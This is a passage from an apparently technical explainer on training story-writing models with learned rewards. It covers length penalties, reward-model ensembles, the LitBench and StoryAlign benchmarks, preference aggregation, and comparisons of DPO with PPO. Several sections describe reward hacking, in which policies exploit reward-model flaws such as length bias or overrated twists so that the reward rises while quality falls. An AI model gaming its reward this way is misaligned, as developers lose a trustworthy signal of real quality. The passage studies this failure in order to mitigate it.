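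A length penalty can keep answers from growing longer during training against a learned reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO training without one doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling each reward by the answer's length relative to others in its group kept the average at 1,178, and the model's score on a general chat benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *StoryLens* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite stories for particular readers, uses a gentler penalty that applies only when a rewrite's length falls outside a set range, and gives it a weight of 0.15 beside the reward model's score.

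A length penalty can make shortness a goal in itself. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, fine-tuned a model with such a penalty. It learned to choose the shorter of two ways to say the same thing, even where people would usually choose the longer one, and it did the same with constructions that had not appeared in training. Leaving out an optional "that" now and then is harmless, but a story shortened this way throughout would be tiring to read. A penalty that applies only outside a length range, as in *StoryLens*, should create less of this pressure.

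The developer can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of doing this. Say three reward models give one lighthouse story 6, 6 and 9, and give another 6.5 each:

| Rule | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7 | 6.5 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 6 | 6.5 |

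The average favours the first story, even if the 9 is a mistake, so a policy can still exploit one faulty model. The other two rules favour the second story, because they are suspicious of disagreement. (The "half" is a setting that the developer chooses.)

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that extra reward models take more memory and computing. They also don't help with errors they all share. If the labellers liked long stories too much, every model in the ensemble will have learned that preference, so the models won't disagree about it. And in fiction, a model that gives a story a 9 when the others score it lower may be right. A rule that marks down any story the models disagree about could push a policy towards safe, conventional work.

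These four changes limit the effect of the reward model's errors, but they don't make it better at scoring stories. If the developer wants less sentimental endings and the original labellers liked sentimental ones, a stronger KL penalty will only reduce the unwanted shift towards sentimentality, and it will reduce every other change too. OpenAI similarly noted that its method can train a model towards a definition of good behaviour but can't supply the definition.

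Fresh labels can raise the reward more. A developer can pause training at intervals, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that k rounds of this would add βd log k to the reward. On the illustrative curve, two rounds would raise the reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

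### What later work kept and replaced

Much of the 2020 method is still in use, though the models are obsolete. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the dominant approach as a reward model trained on preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, now using either PPO or GRPO. Researchers also still use the Reddit summaries as a standard test, for example in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the overoptimisation curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not remove the decline. In a 2026 experiment with rewards from comparing stories, the reward again rose while the quality of the stories stalled.

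Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that recent projects using rule-based rewards have dropped the fixed KL penalty because it slows learning, but that dropping it with a learned reward model invites reward hacking. One alternative is to replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time, as DeepSeek did. Ackermann and colleagues propose another, gradient regularisation, which steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply after a small change to the model, on the theory that narrow peaks in the reward are often mistakes. On the Reddit summaries, this beat the ordinary KL penalty according to a GPT judge. Their other tests were in mathematics, so its value for fiction is unknown.

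Developers have also changed who or what does the judging. For example, a language model labelled DeepSeek-R1's preference pairs. A reward model may now write an assessment as well as give a score. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains such a model for stories, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter version learned to write assessments much more reliably than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. A developer can read an assessment and see, for instance, that the model rated an ending highly for its sentiment, which a score alone would not reveal. This method is slower because the assessments run to between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens, often longer than the stories being judged.

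## LitBench and how well reward models judge stories

A reward model can only train a policy to write well if its scores match readers' opinions. Researchers test this by measuring how often the model picks the story that people preferred from a pair. Random guessing gets 50%. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this kind, built from Reddit votes, and a set of pairs for training. Its best reward models agreed with the votes on 78% of pairs. On other tests, reward models have scored from below 50% to above 80%, depending on who wrote the stories, who judged them and how developers trained the model.

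### Turning votes into preference pairs

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a prompt, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Readers aren't asked to compare two stories, so Fein and colleagues inferred the comparisons by pairing stories written to the same prompt and counting the one with more upvotes as the winner.

Upvotes also depend on how many people saw a story and when. The forum has more than a million stories, so the team could afford to throw most pairs away, and it kept only those that met four conditions:

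1. Both stories have at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and at most 2,048 tokens.
2. The winner's lead is at least 25% of its own votes.
3. The winner appeared later than the loser.
4. Across the whole dataset, winners are shorter than losers as often as they are longer.

The third condition is that the story with more votes must have been posted later. If one lighthouse story goes up an hour after the prompt and gets 80 votes, and another goes up the next day and gets 40, the second may be just as good but have reached fewer readers, so LitBench discards the pair. It keeps the pair if the later story has more votes, because that story won despite having less time to collect them.

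The fourth condition controls for length. Before the team applied it, 65.25% of the winners were longer than the losers, so a program that always chose the longer story would have scored about 65%. The team grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won about equally often, which would lower the program's score to about 50%.

This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. To check that the filters were worth the lost data, the team trained small reward models on two larger sets, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, and tested them on the balanced test pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the timing condition, and at 70% with the timing condition but without the length condition. In the second case, the reward model chose the longer story in most pairs. More data of the same kind could not fix this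 because it would have the same bias. A policy trained against such a model could raise its reward by padding its stories.

### What an upvote measures

Even after filtering, some labels are nearly random. The closest pairs have about 14 votes to 10, and two equally popular stories would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. No reward model could score 100% on such pairs, and the highest possible score is unknown.

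The votes also reflect the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many of the losers felt dry or had too many characters. In one 50-word winner, a woman who seems to be singing to thunderous applause turns out to be in the shower.

A statistical analysis of the pairs found similar patterns. Stories were more likely to win if they had witty dialogue, showed characters' inner thoughts or referred to themselves as stories, and less likely to win if they had long passages of world-building. The simple model used in the analysis predicted only 61.2% of the results, so it describes just part of the forum's taste. Still, a developer who used these votes as a reward would probably get more punchlines, even from prompts that call for a quiet story.

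### What LitBench found

Fein and colleagues trained two main kinds of reward model. One was a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each story a score. The other was a generative reward model, a language model that takes a pair of stories and outputs "A" or "B" to pick one. The best of each kind reached 78% accuracy.

LitBench also tested language models as judges without training them on the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and GPT-4.1 at 70%. Two small open models scored 58% and 60%. These judges all date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

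The trained models had at most 12 billion parameters, and training one took between three hours and a day on a machine with eight GPUs. A developer who wants a model with different taste can therefore retrain one with little compute, but needs thousands of pairs that reflect that taste. With an untrained judge, the developer only has to rewrite the instructions, but the untrained judge was about five percentage points less accurate at predicting Reddit's preferences.

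A third kind of reward model, which wrote out its reasoning before choosing a story, reached only 72% accuracy. This was surprising because reasoning first helps models a great deal in mathematics.

All these figures are for stories written by people, but a policy in training produces machine-written ones. To test the reward model on machine-written stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They scored the stories with the Bradley–Terry model, and 46 crowd workers compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

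Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that the reward model also works on new machine-written stories. The result is above chance but is weak support, because these were the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 drafts and should have been the easiest to tell apart. The same reward model also did poorly on five other collections of judged writing, largely machine-written text and edited drafts, scoring between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

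### Why other tests give different answers

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, all written by language models, in genres ranging from fiction and poetry to advertising. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (good enough to publish), and the team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. The team also removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that preferences would depend only on the quality of the writing.

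Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and untrained judges averaged 53.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that reasons before it judges, reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging writing may require explicit reasoning.

Their evidence for this is thin. Two other reasoning reward models from the same series scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and untrained judges that reasoned first did no better than those that didn't. The score-only models were also a poor comparison, because three were built for general use and one for mathematics. Two of them have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.

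*Rewarding Creativity* compares reasoning and score-only reward models more fairly, because it trains both kinds for stories, starting from the same language models. On 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, the largest reasoning model scored 68.3% and the largest score-only model scored 54.1%. The reasoning models also scored higher at both smaller sizes.

These are the best results of each kind:

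| Test | Who judged the stories | Score-only reward model | Reasoning reward model | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit voters | 78% | 72% | 73% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Trained annotators | 62.6% | 81.8% | 68.7% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Screenwriters | 54.1% | 68.3% | 62.0% |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the reasoning models were trained differently. LitBench's model imitated explanations written by GPT-4.1, which itself scored only 70% as a judge. The model in *Rewarding Creativity* also began by imitating a stronger model, and reached 63.1%. GRPO training then rewarded it for reaching the right verdict through its own reasoning, which added the last five points.

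The source of the labels may matter too. Screenwriters and trained annotators weigh qualities such as pacing and dialogue, which a model can consider one at a time. An upvote may be a quick reaction to a good joke, which is harder to reason about.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent LitBench scores of between 57.4% and 69.8% for six publicly available reward models. Li and colleagues also trained their own reasoning models on 60,000 pairs that mixed LitBench's training stories with chat, code, mathematics and safety data. The best one scored 69.6%, so the specialised models from 2025 are still about eight points ahead.

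When only the verdict is rewarded, a model choosing between two options can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which training then reinforces. EnGRICH is meant to fix this. Li and colleagues used 12,000 human-written critiques to train a second model, which lists the points a good critique of each pair should cover. A correct verdict gets extra reward if the reasoning covers those points accurately. Rewarding the verdict alone left the LitBench score of a 12-billion-parameter model almost unchanged (67.0% before and 66.7% after), while the full method raised it to 69.6%. However, training the same model with DPO gave 69.3%, so for stories the critiques added little over DPO.

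*StoryAlign* tests models on a harder task, picking the best of four stories, where guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and a reward model the researchers trained scored 75.0%. If choosing the best of four took three independent comparisons, a model would need to get each one right about 91% of the time to reach 75%. But these labels probably suit language models unusually well, because four language models ranked most of the stories. People then checked the rankings, and ranked stories themselves only where the models strongly disagreed.

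*StoryAlign* created about 30,000 of its 100,000 training pairs by having a language model take a story written by a person and make one aspect of it worse, such as the ending. The original became the preferred story and the altered copy the rejected one. A developer could use the same technique to target a specific flaw without having readers label anything. For example, if a policy writes sentimental endings, the developer could ask a model to make good endings sentimental and use the results as rejected examples.

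The reward model could learn to spot machine rewriting instead of sentimentality. *StoryAlign* reports a similar problem with training directly on human stories paired with machine-written ones. The two kinds differed so obviously that the model learned quickly but then performed poorly.

### One score for readers who disagree

All these tests treat one story in each pair as the right choice. Suppose 60% of readers prefer lighthouse story A and 40% prefer story B. A Bradley–Terry model fits this exactly by making the difference between their rewards

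r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

This describes the readers accurately, but training on it does not ensure that the 40% who prefer story B get it. If the reference model is equally likely to write either story, the ideal policy writes A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1, whichever story the reader prefers. With a weak KL penalty, a modest majority can therefore decide almost everything the policy writes.

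The reward also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people would give A 6 out of 10 and B 5, while the other 40% would give A 2 and B 9. The average rating is 4.4 for A and 6.6 for B, but A gets the higher reward because it wins the majority vote.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this as a problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the reader's identity. They prove that with enough data, and with every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against all the others.

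The rule can produce odd results. Add a third story, C, and suppose that 60% of readers rank the stories A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Story | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Story B now gets the highest reward, although most readers prefer A to either of the others. If the dataset contained only A and B, A would get the higher reward. A story's reward therefore depends partly on which other stories are in the dataset.

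Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover people's average rating from comparisons alone. A developer who wants to know how strongly readers feel has to ask them for something more, such as a rating.

Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simplest version, the reward model predicts an average score and a spread, and a large spread pulls the response's predicted win rate in every comparison towards 50%. This distinguishes divisive stories from middling ones. A middling story loses to excellent stories and beats poor ones, whereas a story that half of readers love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against both.

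A developer can use the spread to detect that a dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbot data in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on only one kind of label, the response itself accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind, compared with 53% when they trained on both.

They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises responses that do badly by either standard. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one in 25.1% of cases, and scoring this way with another version of the method cut that to 13.4%.

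That caution makes sense for a chatbot, but in fiction it would favour stories that nobody dislikes over stories that some readers love. A developer could score by the top of the range instead, but Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the cautious version, and not on stories. The method also can't show which readers like which stories, or distinguish disagreement between readers from changes in one reader's mood.

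If developers record who made each choice, they can train separate reward models for different groups of readers. *The Reader is the Metric* found its two groups from the readers' judgments alone, without information about their backgrounds. LitBench's vote totals can't be used this way because they don't show who voted for what.

How far individual readers differ from the average is hard to measure. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 when calculated with Bradley–Terry scores, but 0.43 when calculated from the same votes with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Some users had made only 25 comparisons among 20 models, so much of the apparent disagreement could be noise.

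### When the policy searches for mistakes

A reward model that is right 78% of the time may not be good enough to train against, because its mistakes tend to follow patterns that a policy can exploit. If the mistakes were random, they would largely cancel out. A majority of nine independent judges, each right 78% of the time, would be right about 97% of the time.

Suppose one draft in a hundred ends with a gimmicky twist that the reward model scores far too highly. At most 2% of randomly chosen pairs would contain such a draft, so the fault would hardly affect the reward model's test score. But if the policy generates 64 drafts and the one with the highest reward is kept, there is a 47% chance that at least one has the twist, and that draft will probably be the one kept. Reinforcement learning would then make the twist more frequent in the next round, and the reward would rise while the stories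 got worse, as happened with OpenAI's summaries.

LitBench's test pairs are also easier than the ones that arise in training. It leaves out pairs of stories with similar numbers of votes, while the drafts in a GRPO group are often close in quality. *StoryAlign* came closer to training conditions. For each of about 100 premises, people ranked 16 drafts written by the same language model. StoryAlign's reward models usually picked a better draft than rival reward models did, and picked a worse one in fewer than 30% of cases. But the language model was not being trained on those choices, so the test did not measure how well the reward models hold up when a model can learn to exploit them.

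An imperfect reward model can still improve a policy's writing. *Rewarding Creativity* used its 68%-accurate reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter policy, and people preferred the resulting stories to those from before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons. They also preferred them in 62.7% of comparisons with stories from a policy trained the same way using the less accurate score-only reward model.

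Before training, a developer can have readers compare drafts from the policy to be trained and check whether the reward model prefers the same ones. During training, the highest-scoring drafts need the closest reading, because any way the policy has learned to raise its score without writing better will show up there first.

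## Direct preference optimisation compared with a learned reward model on the same data

RLHF uses preference pairs to train a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from the same objective as RLHF, so in theory both lead to the same optimal policy. In experiments their results often differ, and much of the difference comes from whether the policy learns from its own recent responses or from old ones. The preference data usually affects the results more than the choice of method does.

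### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the ideal policy for the RLHF objective, written here as π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the normaliser, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response y. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π* is ideal, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(policy ‖ π*)

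The policy has no effect on the first term, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

This formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to give the reward for which a known policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it covers every story the model could write about the lighthouse keeper. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both stories answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

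P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log [π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)])

The last step puts the policy in training in place of the unknown π* and adjusts it to predict the readers' choices. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(margin), where

margin = β × (log [π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)] − log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)])

The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward and prove that it can express any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO loses no generality. DPO also keeps that model's weakness of giving each story a single score for all readers.

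Suppose β = 0.1, and training raises the preferred story's log-probability by 5 relative to the reference model and lowers the rejected story's by 5. The margin is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1, and the loss is 0.31. The policy is now about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred story and about 1/148 as likely to write the rejected one.

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred story up and that of the rejected story down, in proportion to a weight of σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 once the margin reaches 1, and 0.73 for a pair with a margin of −1, so the pairs the policy ranks wrongly have the most influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

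### When the preferred story becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose the preferred story's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected story's falls by 20. The margin is 0.1 × (−10 − (−20)) = 1, and the loss is again 0.31, but the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely than the reference model to write the preferred story.

In a preferred story of 650 tokens, the drop in probability makes each token only about 1.5% less likely on average. The policy doesn't need to reproduce that exact story, but training may also suppress qualities the story shares with others. If readers liked its restrained dialogue, training may make restrained dialogue rarer, as long as it makes something in the rejected story rarer still. Two stories written to the same prompt often have a similar style and vocabulary, so making one less likely can easily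 make the other less likely too.

Because probabilities add up to one, any probability the two stories lose goes to other responses that no reader has compared. A program could check those responses in mathematics, but in fiction they might be better than either story or full of odd phrasing, and the DPO loss would be 0.31 either way. RLHF gives some protection because the reward model scores the policy's new stories and can penalise faults it detects.

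A developer can watch for this by tracking the log-probabilities of the preferred stories as well as the margin. Adding −log π(preferred|x) to the loss also directly penalises a fall in the preferred story's probability. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tried this on mathematics but not on open-ended tasks. They saw no benefit, but the probabilities of their preferred responses had not fallen much to begin with.

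### The first comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, using a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than those written by Reddit users about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. Both models then summarised news articles without further training, and GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%.

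In another test, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic classifier defined the true reward, so the team could measure each method's reward exactly. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL distance, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods maximise the same objective, so the difference reflects how well each one optimised it.

PPO has many settings, and choosing them poorly can make the method seem worse than it is. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes from later studies that RLHF can outperform DPO when developers tune PPO carefully.

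### Ivison and colleagues' comparison

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets, with the larger ones cut to 60,908 pairs. Both methods started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. For each dataset, the team trained one copy with DPO. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs and used it to train another copy with PPO, on prompts from the same dataset. PPO generated extra responses during training but used no extra labels. The team tested the models on 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

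| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes between chatbots) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF (people's choices between an assistant's answers) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI-generated data) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI ratings of several qualities, averaged) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data made a much larger difference. Across 14 datasets, the average score with DPO ranged from 51.5, well below the starting model, to 61.0. In the table, DPO trained on any of the other four datasets scores higher than PPO trained on the Chatbot Arena votes.

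A larger reward model helped only slightly, given the extra compute it needs. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the UltraFeedback result from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The team also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of data. This raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained against it scored 61.6, slightly below the original 62.2.

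None of the 11 benchmarks tests fiction, and PPO's lead came mainly from skills that matter little for writing a short story. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding, 1.3 in reasoning and 2.3 in safety, trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness, and was about level in factual knowledge and instruction following. Without coding and reasoning, the average difference is close to zero. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models wrote out their reasoning more often, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

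On AlpacaEval 2, the test closest to writing, PPO scored an average of 3.4 points higher than DPO. This favours PPO for open-ended responses, at least when an LLM is the judge. With longer PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while results on mathematics and on following precise instructions fell, so a developer who checked only AlpacaEval would have missed the decline.

The findings about data may be more useful to a developer working on stories. UltraFeedback's labels worked better when they were based on the average of ratings for separate qualities (61.0) than on a single overall score (60.3). The quality of the responses in the pairs mattered little. Training on 10,000 pairs written by strong models gave 57.3, compared with 58.1 for middling models and 57.5 for weak ones. If the same is true of fiction, a limited budget is better spent on judging drafts carefully than on obtaining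 polished ones.

RLHF can also use prompts that have no labelled responses, since the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on school mathematics from 46% to 62% using mathematics prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A developer could add thousands of story premises without asking anyone to compare stories based on them. But the smaller reward models did poorly on prompts unlike those in their training data, so one trained on Reddit stories might be unreliable for, say, historical fiction.

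### Training on old or new responses

PPO uses a different loss from ordinary DPO, and it learns from responses that the current policy has just written. Ordinary DPO is offline, so its responses are fixed before training starts. As the policy changes, those responses become less like its own, and its new faults never appear in the training pairs. In online DPO, the current policy writes new responses throughout training, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with the usual DPO loss.

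To separate the effect of the loss from the effect of fresh responses, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with offline, online and semi-online DPO. In semi-online DPO, the copy of the policy that writes the responses is updated only every few training steps. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. In separate runs on ordinary user requests, an existing reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair.

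| Method | Math500 (accuracy, %) | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

GPT-4o judged the two chat tests. Moving from offline to online DPO added 23 points on AlpacaEval 2, while online DPO and GRPO differed by less than 4 points on both tests, with each method ahead on one. Training on fresh responses therefore mattered far more than the choice of loss. Semi-online DPO achieved much of the gain from online training, and nearly all of it on AlpacaEval 2.

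In the chat experiments, the reward model also labelled the offline pairs, so the comparison isn't evidence against learned rewards. Online DPO needs a judge, usually a reward model or an LLM, to label new responses throughout training. This removes the main convenience of DPO and can bring back reward hacking. Responses in these runs grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. To address this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose the saved model with the best reward after correcting for length.

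Training only on user requests also reduced the online DPO model's accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on requests and mathematics together raised accuracy to 57.3% and produced a higher AlpacaEval 2 score, 65.6, than training on requests alone. Developers who want to improve a model's storytelling can mix in some tasks with checkable answers to help preserve its general abilities.

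Other comparisons mostly agree that fresh responses help, with one exception. *WildReward* (2026) used the same reward model for online and offline DPO, and found clear gains from online DPO and almost none from offline. It counts AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard as creative writing tests, but both consist of general requests. The exception is *CroCo* (2026), where offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points on Danish-language tasks, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop, in which the policy produces more and more of the responses that the reward model overrates. The differences are small, but the explanation fits what happened to OpenAI's over-optimised summaries, and it implies that fresh responses help only if the reward model can assess them well.

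The policy must also be able to write some good responses for the judge to select. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on school mathematics. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, online reinforcement learning cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and did slightly worse. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, online reinforcement learning scored 58.0%, compared with 49.8% for DPO. At that size, the study also tested 20 variants of DPO, with five runs of each, and none was significantly better than the original. Most developers are therefore likely to gain more from trying different data or fresh responses than from trying another version of the loss.

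### What is known about stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov used online DPO to train policies to write stories. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter judge on LitBench's Reddit pairs until it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They used this reference judge in place of human readers, much as Gao and colleagues had used their gold model. It labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and the team trained smaller judges on these labelled pairs. During online DPO, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and a smaller judge picked the better one. The reference judge rated the results.

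Policies trained with larger judges performed better, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge reached a peak Elo rating of 1719, almost the same as an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge (1736). A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

The most accurate judge was not always the best one to train with. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference judge more often on the fixed pairs of stories, but judges that only answered A or B led to higher peak ratings in seven of eight settings, by an average of 126 points across all eight. One reasoning judge was right 79.2% of the time after the judge was trained for 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy.

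The reference judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the two sets of stories. It chose the story from a policy trained by a non-reasoning judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the question.

A small β worked best. In a separate set of runs, the peak rating rose from about 380 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested. But a high rating did not guarantee varied writing, since 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy opened with the same line.

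This experiment shows that online DPO can optimise stories for a learned judge, but no person rated the results, so it doesn't show that readers would like them more. It also includes no comparison with PPO or GRPO. In their multiple-choice study, Zhang and colleagues tested both DPO and RLHF on a writing benchmark, and RLHF scored much higher, but the two methods were trained on different data. The best same-data comparison on a task that resembles writing is still Rafailov and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries, which DPO narrowly won.

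*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model to write product reviews in the style of particular Amazon users. DPO worked better when the rejected examples were real reviews by other users than when a language model had written them. Word overlap with the user's actual review was 0.360 in the first case and 0.332 in the second. A likely reason, as with *StoryAlign*'s reward model, is that machine-written examples teach the model to tell people from machines, which is easier than learning one person's taste. Several DPO variants did no better than the original on the review task either.

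### When the methods should differ in theory

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies if they have unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent both the readers' taste and the ideal policy. Su and colleagues question the link between DPO and its derivation. In their analysis, the distribution that the DPO loss aims for is not the ideal policy π*. In practice, data and models are both limited, and Shi and colleagues work out what happens when one of the models falls short:

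| | Reward model can represent readers' taste | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the case |

A reward model that can't represent readers' taste passes its errors on to the policy, whereas DPO learns directly from readers' choices. If only the policy model is too limited to represent the ideal policy, RLHF does better because it can learn the right reward and then search for the best policy the model can represent. Online DPO can't always match RLHF in this case. When both models are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

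Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder task than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished text, while a policy has to choose each token according to everything that could follow. For example, a reward model may easily recognise that a twist is surprising but fair. To write that twist, the policy has to plant a clue on the first page, and under DPO it has to learn the clue's value from a single preference label for the whole story.

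This also affects how many comparisons each method needs. Suppose a text has d measurable features, readers care about only k of them, and there are n comparisons. Shi and colleagues construct a simple task in which DPO's error is proportional to d/n, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reduce it to roughly k log d / n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. They confirmed the general pattern with GPT-2 models and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, where separate reward models learned more from small datasets than DPO did. It is unclear whether taste in fiction depends on so few features, since LitBench's list of story features captured only part of what Reddit's voters liked.

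Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed a simplified setting in which rewards and log-probabilities are built from weighted features. Leaving aside constants and the effect of the KL penalty itself, the error is about

√(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO

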